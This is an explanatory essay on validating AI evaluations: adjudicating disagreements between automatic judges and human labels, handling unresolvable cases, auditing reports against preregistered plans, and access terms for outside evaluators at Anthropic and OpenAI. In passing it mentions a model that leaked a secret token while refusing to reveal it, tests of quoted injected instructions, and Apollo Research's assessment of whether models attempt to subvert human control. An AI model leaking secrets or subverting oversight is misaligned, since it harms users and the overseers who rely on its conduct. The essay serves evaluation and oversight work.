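An evaluator with a small enough dataset can avoid weights by having people label a sample chosen without regard to disagreements. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, did this for an automatic scorer that checked whether data-analysis agents had completed their tasks. After freezing the scorer, they had two annotators independently label 200 agent runs from 20 tasks that were not in the human audits used to develop it. The annotators agreed on every run, and the scorer matched them on 192. The other eight were successful runs that the scorer had marked as failures.

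The scorer's 96% accuracy was not enough to compare methods reliably, because four of its eight errors fell on one method, in which a second attempt checks the first answer against the source data. On the 20 main tasks with corrupted tool results, the scorer gave this method a success rate of 80%, while the annotators gave it 100%, level with the best method tested. Sampling from every condition lets the evaluator report the scorer's error rate for each one, and keeping condition names out of the file prevents the annotators' expectations from producing the difference.

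## Sorting disagreements by whether the instrument could resolve them

After adjudication, the tool's output will still differ from some of the reference labels. A single count of these mismatches combines tool errors, labelling errors, vague rules and cases too close to call, although each needs a different response. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person rechecked a language model's judgements of 521 fields from bibliographic entries and disagreed with 102 of them. Two labelling conventions accounted for 66 of these disagreements, one for mismatched entry types and one for preprint identifiers used in place of the published papers' identifiers. Someone who counted all 102 as model errors might retrain the model, although most of the cases needed a decision about the conventions.

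Some published schemes do not allow for that. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember facts about their users, a linguist examined cases where automatic judges disagreed with the human labels. The linguist sorted them by whether the judge had rated the answer too low, too high, or differently without changing the verdict. All three categories assume the human label is correct.

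### Six explanations, tested in order

The evaluator can test each mismatch against six explanations, from the top of the table down, and stop at the first that fits.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The case falls outside what the instrument measures | The registered scope excludes it, or the tool and the reference label answer different questions | Report it separately, or choose a label that fits the claim |
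| The evidence was incomplete | The file lacks something that the original record contains | Restore the evidence and label the case again |
| The rubric allows both answers | People agree on the facts, and each can defend their label from the written rule | Rewrite the rubric and relabel every case the change affects |
| The difference lies below the resolution bound | An independent measurement puts it below the registered figure | Report a limit |
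| The tool is wrong | Blind adjudicators confirm the reference label | Repair the tool and test it on new cases |
| The reference label is wrong | Blind adjudicators reject it and support the tool | Correct the label and check a sample of agreed cases |

Blaming the tool or the reference label makes sense only if the case has one right answer and both the tool and the labellers had the means to find it. The first four tests check this. They concern only the case, so people can apply them without seeing the tool's output.

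The resolution bound is the smallest difference that the evaluator trusts the instrument to detect, based on the noise measured in the pilot. The relevant difference is the gap in quality between two essays if the instrument is picking the better one, or an essay's distance from the pass mark if the instrument is passing or failing it.

Split votes can come from an ambiguous rubric or from a difference too small to detect, and comparing several cases can help show which. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay marked by three examiners and three language models. They agreed on which citation the candidate had left out, but the marking regulation did not say which band such an answer belonged in. One examiner marked strictly, two marked generously, and the models fell in between. Each of the six kept to the same reading in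 all three disputed cases, whereas noise would probably have shifted their positions from case to case. An evaluator can also ask the same raters to mark the essay again, since a rater with a settled reading should repeat the mark and one who is guessing often will not.

Rewriting a rubric may make raters more consistent without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method that finds the rubric clauses on which automatic judges disagree and clarifies them without using human labels. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with the experts. On two other datasets, the method made no clear difference. The evaluator therefore needs new human labels after changing a rubric.

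### Two published schemes

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested an AI system on questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions from the patient's records. They agreed on 326. A senior haematologist settled another 143 and sorted the disagreements into five categories:

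- **Equivalent answers** (56), which differed only in wording or format.
- **Clinically insignificant disagreement** (52), where one oncologist had made a mistake that would not change a decision.
- **Clinically significant disagreement** (12), where the answers would lead to different care.
- **Ambiguous question or evidence** (10).
- **Different levels of detail** (5), where both answers were correct.

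The other eight had no category because one oncologist had abstained. In 61 of the 143 cases, the two oncologists had given the same answer in different words or at different levels of detail. A scorer that required an exact match would have counted all 61 as disagreements. The remedy is to specify the level of detail in the rubric or to accept both answers.

The same haematologist later sorted 115 questions where the AI system's answer differed from the final reference answer. The system had made 33 clinically significant errors and 24 insignificant ones, and had given six partly correct answers. The records supported both answers in 39 cases, the reference answer was wrong in 11, and the software had failed in two.

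*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes a two-stage scheme for tests of whether a model can tell a real instruction from one it is only meant to read, such as a command quoted on a web page. Evaluators first record separately whether the model completed the task, followed the policy and created a risk, and they don't have to agree. An adjudicator then traces each disagreement to one of four sources. Items with no stable answer stay in the benchmark, marked as ambiguous. Reynolds has not yet run this procedure with independent evaluators.

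The table shows roughly how the two schemes correspond to the six explanations.

| Explanation | Moll and colleagues, AI system's mismatches | Reynolds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside what the instrument measures | No category | Conflict between criteria |
| Incomplete evidence | Acceptable or ambiguous (39, shared with the next row) | Missing or different context |
| Rubric allows both answers | Acceptable or ambiguous | Defective item, or unclear policy boundary |
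| Below the resolution bound | No category | No category |
| Tool wrong | Significant, insignificant, partly correct, software failure (65) | No category of its own |
| Reference label wrong | Annotation error (11) | Coding or protocol error |

Neither scheme has a category for differences too small to detect. In the myeloma study, some of these differences may be among the 39 cases where both answers were defensible.

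Sorting disagreements is itself a noisy measurement. An independent oncologist re-sorted 46 of the 115 myeloma cases blind, and agreement across the six categories was 0.667, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.802 when Moll and colleagues merged the categories into three levels of severity. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people agreed well on whether answers were correct (0.80) but much less on which of 13 types each answer was (0.41, or 0.31 by a stricter measure). An evaluator should therefore use few categories, have two people sort at least a sample, and avoid drawing conclusions from small differences between category counts.

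### The target and the output format

A tool and a reference label can disagree even when both are right, because they may be right about different things. In a pilot by Reynolds, a model refused to reveal a secret token but quoted it while explaining the refusal. A single pass-or-fail label would have hidden either the refusal or the leak.

Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, measured how much the choice of reference label matters, using 720 replies from language models. Half were replies to prompts meant to bring out a bad trait, such as flattery, and half to neutral prompts. One label, exposure, recorded which kind of prompt had produced the reply. The other, manifestation, recorded whether the trait appeared in it. The trait appeared in only about 61% of the 360 replies to trait-inducing prompts. An evaluator who scored verdicts against the exposure label would count a correct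 verdict of "no trait" as a mistake for the other 139.

Shin scored two instruments against both labels. The auditor was a small specialised model, and the judge was a leading general model. Each figure is the chance that an instrument scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing would give 0.5.

| Output | Exposure: auditor | Exposure: judge | Manifestation: auditor | Manifestation: judge |
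|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor gives a score, judge gives yes or no | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Both give a score | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Both give yes or no | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.660 | 0.811 |

The auditor clearly beat the judge only on exposure, and only when it could give a graded score while the judge had to answer yes or no. When both used the same format, the gap on exposure was small enough to be chance. The judge led on manifestation in every format. Shin also gave the judge a separate question for each target, which may have helped its scores. The manifestation label came from another automatic judge, so some of the judge's lead may come from the similarity between the two models.

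A resolution bound therefore applies to an instrument only with the target and output format used in the pilot. If the judge gave scores out of 100 in the pilot, the bound does not apply when the same judge answers yes or no.

### A thousand comparisons

Suppose an automatic judge picks the better essay in each of 1,000 pairs. A large human panel has scored every essay out of ten, and the reference label is the essay with the higher score. In the pilot, the judge's resolution bound was estimated at half a point. In 300 pairs, the panel's scores differ by less than that, and the judge matches the reference label in 150 of them, the rate expected by chance. In the other 700, it matches 630 times.

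| Treatment of the 300 unresolvable pairs | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count them like any others | 780 / 1,000 | 78% |
| Drop only the 150 mismatches | 780 / 850 | 92% |
| Drop all 300 | 630 / 700 | 90%, at 70% coverage |
| Count all 300 as mismatches | 630 / 1,000 | 63% |
| Count all 300 as matches | 930 / 1,000 | 93% |

Coverage is the share of cases that the agreement figure is based on. The 90% figure describes how well the judge does when the difference is large enough for it to detect. The 78% figure is an accurate match rate, but it includes 150 matches that occurred by chance and is a poor guide to how the judge does on either group of pairs.

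Dropping only the mismatches is wrong because it keeps the lucky matches. Here it adds just two points to the judge's score, but the distortion grows as the judge gets worse and more cases become unresolvable. If 600 pairs were below the bound and the judge matched only 60% of the other 400, keeping the 300 lucky matches would raise its score from 60% to 77%.

The last two rows give bounds over all 1,000 pairs. They show what agreement would be if every unresolvable pair had gone against the judge, or in its favour. If c is coverage and a is agreement on the resolvable cases, the bounds are

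c × a and c × a + (1 − c).

The width of these bounds always equals the unresolvable share, here 30 points. They are not a confidence interval, so testing more pairs of the same kind would not narrow them. Sampling error is separate and is about two points either way for the 90% figure.

Medical testing has a similar practice for unclear results. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that discarding them will probably bias the estimates. One option it gives is to report the results twice, counting the unclear ones first as positive and then as negative.

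### "The instrument could not have told"

An evaluator can excuse any failure by attributing it to limited resolution. A tool that answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get about 500 right. If the evaluator attributed every wrong answer to limited resolution and dropped it, the tool would score 100%.

Forensic scientists have argued about this problem for years. Firearm examiners compare marks on spent cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them, and they can answer "inconclusive". In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons with known answers. When the cases came from different guns, the examiners correctly said so in 99.1% of their definite answers but in only 63.5% of all answers, because 35.9% were inconclusive. When the cases came from the same gun, only 6.5% of answers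 were inconclusive.

The rate of "inconclusive" answers was about 5.6 times as high for pairs from different guns as for pairs from the same gun. If examiners gave that answer only when the marks carried no information, the two rates would be about equal. Some examiners often gave it for pairs from different guns, while others rarely or never did. This suggests that personal habits or laboratory rules played a part as well as the marks.

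Examiners can have honest reasons for giving an inconclusive answer. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report on a laboratory's quality-control programme, compares such an answer to a detection limit in toxicology and recommends that examiners record the reason for each one. In *Reply to Kukucka*, a defence of their study of handwriting examiners, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) count inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct decisions. This is sound as long as readers can see how many there were. According to *A call for open science in forensics*, well over 40% of answers in the Ames II study of firearm examiners were inconclusive.

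*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes how the excuse worked in a 2023 proficiency test. Examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of them. One bullet came from a completely different type of gun, and 275 examiners correctly ruled it out, but a few answered "inconclusive". A report by the examiners' professional association said that answer would be inappropriate if the difference was "discernible". Scurich and Albright reply that it plainly was, since 275 examiners had seen it. In general, if comparable instruments can resolve a case, the one that failed has a fault that needs repair.

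On the other three bullets, about 19% of answers wrongly named the known gun, and nearly half were inconclusive. After trials at three laboratories, the test provider had decided to accept inconclusive answers, so it scored them as correct. A rule set in advance can therefore still be too lenient.

### The defence

An evaluator who wants to exclude unresolvable cases can guard against the excuse with four rules:

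1. **Set the bound first.** Register the resolution bound and a minimum coverage before the main results exist.
2. **Measure each difference independently.** Use a human panel or cases built with a known difference, not the tool's own scores.
3. **Sort every case blind.** The people sorting should not know whether the tool matched the reference label, and they should sort the agreements as well.
4. **Exclude both kinds.** Leave out matches and mismatches below the bound, and report coverage and the bounds over all cases.

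Setting the bound first matters even for an evaluator who follows the other rules. In the essay example, suppose that 100 pairs lie just above the bound and the judge matches 70 of them. Raising the bound to exclude them would leave 560 matches in 600 pairs, increasing agreement from 90% to 93% but reducing coverage to 60%. A minimum coverage of, say, 65% would rule this out and also prevent a very noisy judge from benefiting from the wide bound its noise produces.

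Without an independent measure of the difference between two essays, a judge that gave every essay seven out of ten would make every pair unresolvable and could never be counted wrong. A milder version of this occurs in practice. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges rating one response at a time often gave two responses the same score. Counting these ties as correct greatly raised the judges' agreement with the reference preferences, to 92.6% in one case and 85.9% in another.

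Removing a doubtful item's agreements along with its disagreements can make a tool look worse, as it did in the pilot by Reynolds. One item told models to follow "the previous instruction" after two conflicting ones, and the expected response was to point out the ambiguity. All three models picked an instruction instead, though not all the same one. Reynolds decided that the expected response needed review but left it unchanged, because revising it after seeing the models' answers would have broken the protocol. Setting the item aside raised the models' score on paired tests from 12 out of 24 to 12 out of 21. It lowered an automatic judge's score for explaining failures from 6 out of 18 to 4 out of 15, because two of the judge's matches were with labels Reynolds no longer trusted.

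The myeloma study followed the same rule when excluding questions but not when reviewing mismatches. Moll and colleagues excluded 31 questions before testing the AI system, nearly all because both oncologists had abstained, so the exclusions could not favour the system. But the haematologist looked for defensible alternatives and faulty reference answers only where the system had failed to match, and was not formally blinded to its performance. Counting the 50 cases found that way as correct would raise the share of full matches from 75% to 86%. Nobody checked the 354 full matches for faulty reference answers that the system shared. The study's 12.2% error rate, which leaves out those 50 cases, is therefore probably somewhat too low.

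The evaluator can also use the excluded cases to check whether the judge really couldn't tell the essays apart. If it couldn't, it should match about half of the 300 close pairs, usually between 133 and 167 if it is guessing at random. If the judge matched 210, it could partly resolve these pairs and the bound is probably too high. If it matched 90, it has a consistent bias, perhaps towards longer essays, and needs repair.

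### When people disagree for good reasons

When people label the same case differently, some may have made mistakes, or the case may have more than one reasonable answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to choose one answer when several seem reasonable. They suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

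Requiring raters to choose a single label can make them appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose a judge and a group of people agree about 80 of 100 comments and all think the other 20 could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic. If the people choose "toxic" for those 20 and the judge chooses "not toxic", measured agreement is 80%, although their views are identical. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models that rated comments for toxicity and found that the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected.

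Checking how often people disagree with each other can help show whether a tool's disagreements with them come from the tool or the task. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users challenge what they have said. An automatic judge and an expert agreed only moderately about what became of the disputed claim (0.52, where 0 is chance), and two experts working independently agreed only slightly more (0.54). The distinction is evidently hard to apply, so replacing the judge might not help much. The judge could still have faults of its own, because the two sets of disagreements may have been about different responses.

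Evaluations should count uncertain answers separately from contradictory ones. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models labelled court opinions and could answer "hard to say". They were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. Most mismatches came from a model not committing to an answer rather than taking the opposite view. If the annotators split three ways, not committing may be the best available answer.

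*CulturalRiddles* found that disagreement between two automatic judges can also point to items that people find hard. Agreement is weaker evidence that an item is easy, since the two judges both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected.

### When too much is unresolvable

Whether a study can answer its question depends on both the claim and the share of pairs the instrument cannot resolve. Suppose the registered gate for the essay judge required 80% agreement. The judge passes on pairs that differ by at least half a point, where its agreement is 90%. The result for all pairs is open, because overall agreement could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. If a judge matches 90% of the resolvable pairs, those pairs must make up at least 89% of the total (0.80 / 0.90) to show 80% agreement overall. If more than about 11% of the pairs differ by less than half a point, the study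 cannot establish the broader claim at that rate, however many pairs it includes.

Comparisons between systems are even more vulnerable, because the share of answers the instrument cannot resolve can easily exceed the gap between the systems. On the hardest myeloma questions, the AI system led one of the simpler methods by 9.4 percentage points over ten runs. In the run that the haematologist sorted, 18 of the system's 90 answers to those questions (20%) differed from the reference but were still defensible. Moll and colleagues did not sort the simpler method's mismatches, so defensible answers could also account for some of its deficit.

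If coverage falls below the registered minimum, the evaluator should report that the study could not answer its question. A narrower claim about large differences may still be worth publishing, but the evaluator should label it exploratory if it was not in the plan. Otherwise, the next study needs a more precise instrument or cases that differ more, as in the observer study by Zhu and Zhang.

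## Checking a finished evaluation against its plan

An evaluator can register a careful plan, depart from it, and still publish a convincing report. Authors rarely draw attention to an outcome they have dropped, so a reader, reviewer or regulator has to put the report next to the plan and compare them:

1. Find the plan and its date. Someone other than the evaluator should have recorded the date, and it should come before the first run. Look for other plans by the same team, in case it registered several and published one.
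2. Match each registered outcome to a reported one. Start from the plan, because a search that starts from the report will miss whatever the evaluator left out.
3. List every outcome that the evaluator added, dropped, redefined or moved between primary and secondary, and note which of these changes the evaluator disclosed.
4. Read the amendments, and compare their dates with the date on which anyone could first see results.
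5. Recompute the headline result using the registered metric, exclusions and decision rule.
6. Look for the full list of predictions, the adjudicated sample (including cases on which the tool and the annotators agreed) and the share of cases that the instrument could not resolve.

A mismatch between an evaluation and its plan is a reason to ask the evaluator for an explanation, but it does not prove misconduct. If no plan exists, the reader should treat every analysis as exploratory.

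### An invented report

Suppose a developer publishes a report headlined "New agent completes more office tasks". The new agent succeeded on 77.9% of tasks and the old one on 72.9%, and the 95% interval for the difference is 1.8 to 8.2 points. The plan's date in a public registry is 3 March, a week before the first run, so the report passes the first check.

Under the plan, both agents would attempt 600 tasks three times each, and an automatic judge would pass or fail each finished document. The primary outcome was success on the first attempt. The developer could claim an improvement only if the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero.

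| Registered outcome | In the report | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt (primary) | Appendix only | Demoted |
| Median cost per task | As planned | None |
| Share of runs with unrequested changes to files | Missing | Dropped |
| Judge's agreement with people on 400 random runs | Given for 300 "resolvable" runs | Redefined |
| None | Success in at least one of three attempts (headline) | Added |

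The developer disclosed none of these changes. The only amendment, dated 16 March, removed 20 tasks because of "faulty input files". The run logs show that the judge had already scored every first attempt by 14 March. On their first attempts, the old agent had completed six of the 20 tasks and the new agent one other, so the input files for at least seven tasks were usable. Removing the 20 tasks also helped the new agent.

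To recompute the headline, the reader needs the number of tasks on which only the new agent succeeded (b), the number on which only the old agent did (c), and the total (n). The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

On first attempts at all 600 tasks, b is 66 and c is 54. The lead is therefore 12/600, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.8.

| Analysis | Old agent | New agent | Lead | 95% interval |
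|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered: first attempt, 600 tasks | 61.0% | 63.0% | 2.0 points | −1.6 to 5.6 |
| First attempt, 580 tasks left after the amendment | 62.1% | 65.0% | 2.9 points | −0.7 to 6.5 |
| Published: any of three attempts, 580 tasks | 72.9% | 77.9% | 5.0 points | 1.8 to 8.2 |

The registered metric failed, with or without the amendment, and the developer replaced it with one that passed, success in any of three attempts. The new metric is sensible for customers who can recognise a good document and discard the others. The developer could have reported it as exploratory and then tested it on new tasks.

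If the appendix gave only the two first-attempt success rates, the reader could still use the formula for separate samples. That gives a wider interval, from −3.5 to 7.5.

The developer had also registered four predictions but reported only two. It predicted that the new agent would cost less per task (75% probability) and that the cost would fall by at least a tenth (70%). Both came true, for an average Brier score of 0.08. A third prediction, that the new agent would lead by at least 3 points on first attempts (80%), was wrong. Including it worsens the average to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Nobody outside the company can score the fourth, about unrequested changes to files, because the developer dropped that outcome.

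In the report, the judge agreed with people on 282 of 300 runs (94%). The plan specified 400 runs, so coverage was 75%, and agreement over all 400 could be anywhere from 70.5% to 95.5%. The plan allowed no conclusion about the agents if coverage fell below 80%, so even a significant result on first attempts would not have supported the headline. The plan also called for blind adjudicators to review 60 runs on which the judge and the annotators agreed, but the report covers only the disagreements. A reviewer should ask for those 60 labels and the missing results on file changes before relying on any part of the report.

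### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have much longer experience with registered plans. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance.

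Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as their main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, which is not far from the earlier rate.

This comparison is observational, and other things changed over the same decades. Standard treatment improved, so new drugs could add less benefit, and earlier researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether industry funding or the choice between a placebo and an active comparison treatment explained the fall, and neither did.

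In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 152 standard papers with 71 registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. This comparison is also observational, and researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. The results supported the first hypothesis in half of the other 30, so replications explain only a small part of the gap. Registered reports also prevent journals from rejecting papers because of null results, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from fixing the analysis in advance.

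Registration achieves less if nobody compares the paper with the plan. The COMPare project, led by the doctor and researcher Ben Goldacre, made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. Although COMPare accepted disclosed changes, 58 of the trials had discrepancies that warranted a correction letter. The journals published only 23 of these letters.

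Some editors objected that COMPare relied on registry entries that were vaguer or more out of date than the full trial protocols. A reviewer of an AI evaluation should therefore ask for the most detailed plan that existed before the run. COMPare measured how often papers departed from their plans, not whether the departures changed the conclusions, so its figures are not a rate of false findings.

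A registered plan may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories using rigorous methods, including preregistration, had replicated their new findings in 86% of attempts. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. The laboratories had preregistered the individual studies but not the analysis behind the headline claim of high replicability, which the paper wrongly described as preregistered. The journal also objected that the researchers had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed other criticisms. The case shows why a reader should check that the plan covers the headline claim, although the retraction doesn't show that the replication rate was false.

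### Who should hold what

In the invented report, the reader could detect the changes because the plan was in a public registry, where the developer could not edit it. The hidden test items should likewise stay with an evaluator who doesn't build or sell the tested system.

Someone other than the adjudicators and the team that built the tool should keep the locked labels and the key to the blinded cases. In a small organisation, a colleague from an unrelated project can do this.

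A contract signed before any results exist should give the evaluator the right to publish. Suppose a developer commissions five independent assessments of a faulty safeguard, and each has a 30% chance of missing the fault. If the developer can block publication, it will have at least one clean report to show 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks from AI, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections.

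An evaluator with the right to publish may still hesitate to offend a client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is hard to meet while developers pay for most of the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that will evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

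### Terms for outside evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The terms they announced that autumn differ considerably in what the evaluators can see and publish.

Anthropic's terms, announced on 15 October, divide outside evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access. SecureBio is in the first, so Anthropic can currently block publication of its findings, though the company says it will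 consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can require METR to remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR's team works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Like a registered exclusion rule, the fixed categories prevent the company from inventing a reason to remove a passage after reading it.

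OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, under terms it sets out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

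| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |
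| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
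| What the evaluator may say about the limits | May publicly question redactions | May explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | May say whether restrictions affected its conclusions; will list requests that OpenAI declined |

All three evaluators can tell readers that something is missing, which is far better than silent removal, but readers still cannot check a conclusion without the evidence for it. Transluce's arrangement partly addresses this by sending the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's rule about staff, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more restrictive. If an employee reveals a problem that Apollo Research cannot establish independently, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo Research may then say that OpenAI declined.

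Under the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. It had already asked for time to fix findings before publication in its September principles, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers. But a delay without a limit works like a veto, especially if the company releases a model in the meantime. A contract could prevent this by naming a date after which the evaluator may publish without further permission.

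Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

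Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve members of the assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they meet. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Transluce confirms that its embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for those reasons is defensible, but the same power would let a company reject a critical evaluator. Publishing the number of rejections and the reasons for them would make misuse easier to spot.

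Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its work to debug models and improve their alignment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but a team that helps fix a model is poorly placed to judge independently whether the fix worked.

Apollo Research has publicly announced four claims it will assess, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. When its two reports appear, readers can also check whether they assess each claim. But the claims as stated include no thresholds, so readers won't be able to recompute a verdict as they could in the office-task example.

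METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows how an evaluator can be open about relying on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, so that readers would know which ones they had to take on trust.

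### Official guidance

The main international guidance comes from a network of ten members that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In July 2026, it published advice for third parties that run automated tests of language models, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) announced. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers much of what a later reader would need:

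- Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they develop or run the test.
- They should record every prompt and setting they tried, what they discarded and why.
- They should keep full logs, including the judge's, with the model version, provider and settings.
- They should check automatic judges against human judgements on a representative sample and report uncertainty.

The network also recommends using separate data to tune the test and to produce the final result. It suggests, as a starting point, a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported evaluation. That split protects against overfitting but makes small differences harder to detect. On a 500-item benchmark, it would leave 100 to 150 items for the final comparison. If two systems disagree on 20% of items, the smallest difference that a paired test can detect 80% of the time rises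 from 5.6 points with all 500 items to between 10 and 13. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark should tune on far fewer items than this split suggests.

Preregistration appears only in the glossary, which calls it best practice and describes it as approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the tested model begins. The main steps do not include registering a plan with a third party, setting a decision rule, dating amendments or adjudicating disagreements blind. The network also excludes interpreting results, agent evaluations and tests of how models tend to behave from the document's scope. An evaluator could therefore follow every main step and still choose the headline metric after seeing the scores. The required records would help a reviewer discover this, but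 only if the evaluator shared them.

The UK AI Security Institute lists how much evaluators should share among the questions that remained open after the network's discussions, along with how flexible report templates should be. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default. It says evaluators should disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it, but may withhold sensitive details, such as test data on biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests that covers what developers tested, how they tested it and how the results influenced their decisions.

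The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers' model evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects what the test was meant to measure, not a flaw in the method), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. These requirements give a regulator grounds to question a switched metric, but they do not require a developer to register its plan before the results exist. Someone could reproduce the best-of-three result in the office-task report without learning when that calculation was chosen.

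Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. They propose a common classification of access levels, because outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time. A regulator could then compare the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI on a fixed scale instead of relying on phrases like "employee-like" and "deep access".

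In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further, proposing that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. One such assumption is that a model that fails a test task could not do the dangerous task the test represents. Under their proposal, development of a high-risk system should stop if the developer cannot justify its assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so the rule could halt a great deal of work. A less drastic version would require developers to file the assumptions with the registered plan. Reviewers could then check whether the safety claims in the finished report still depend on the same assumptions.
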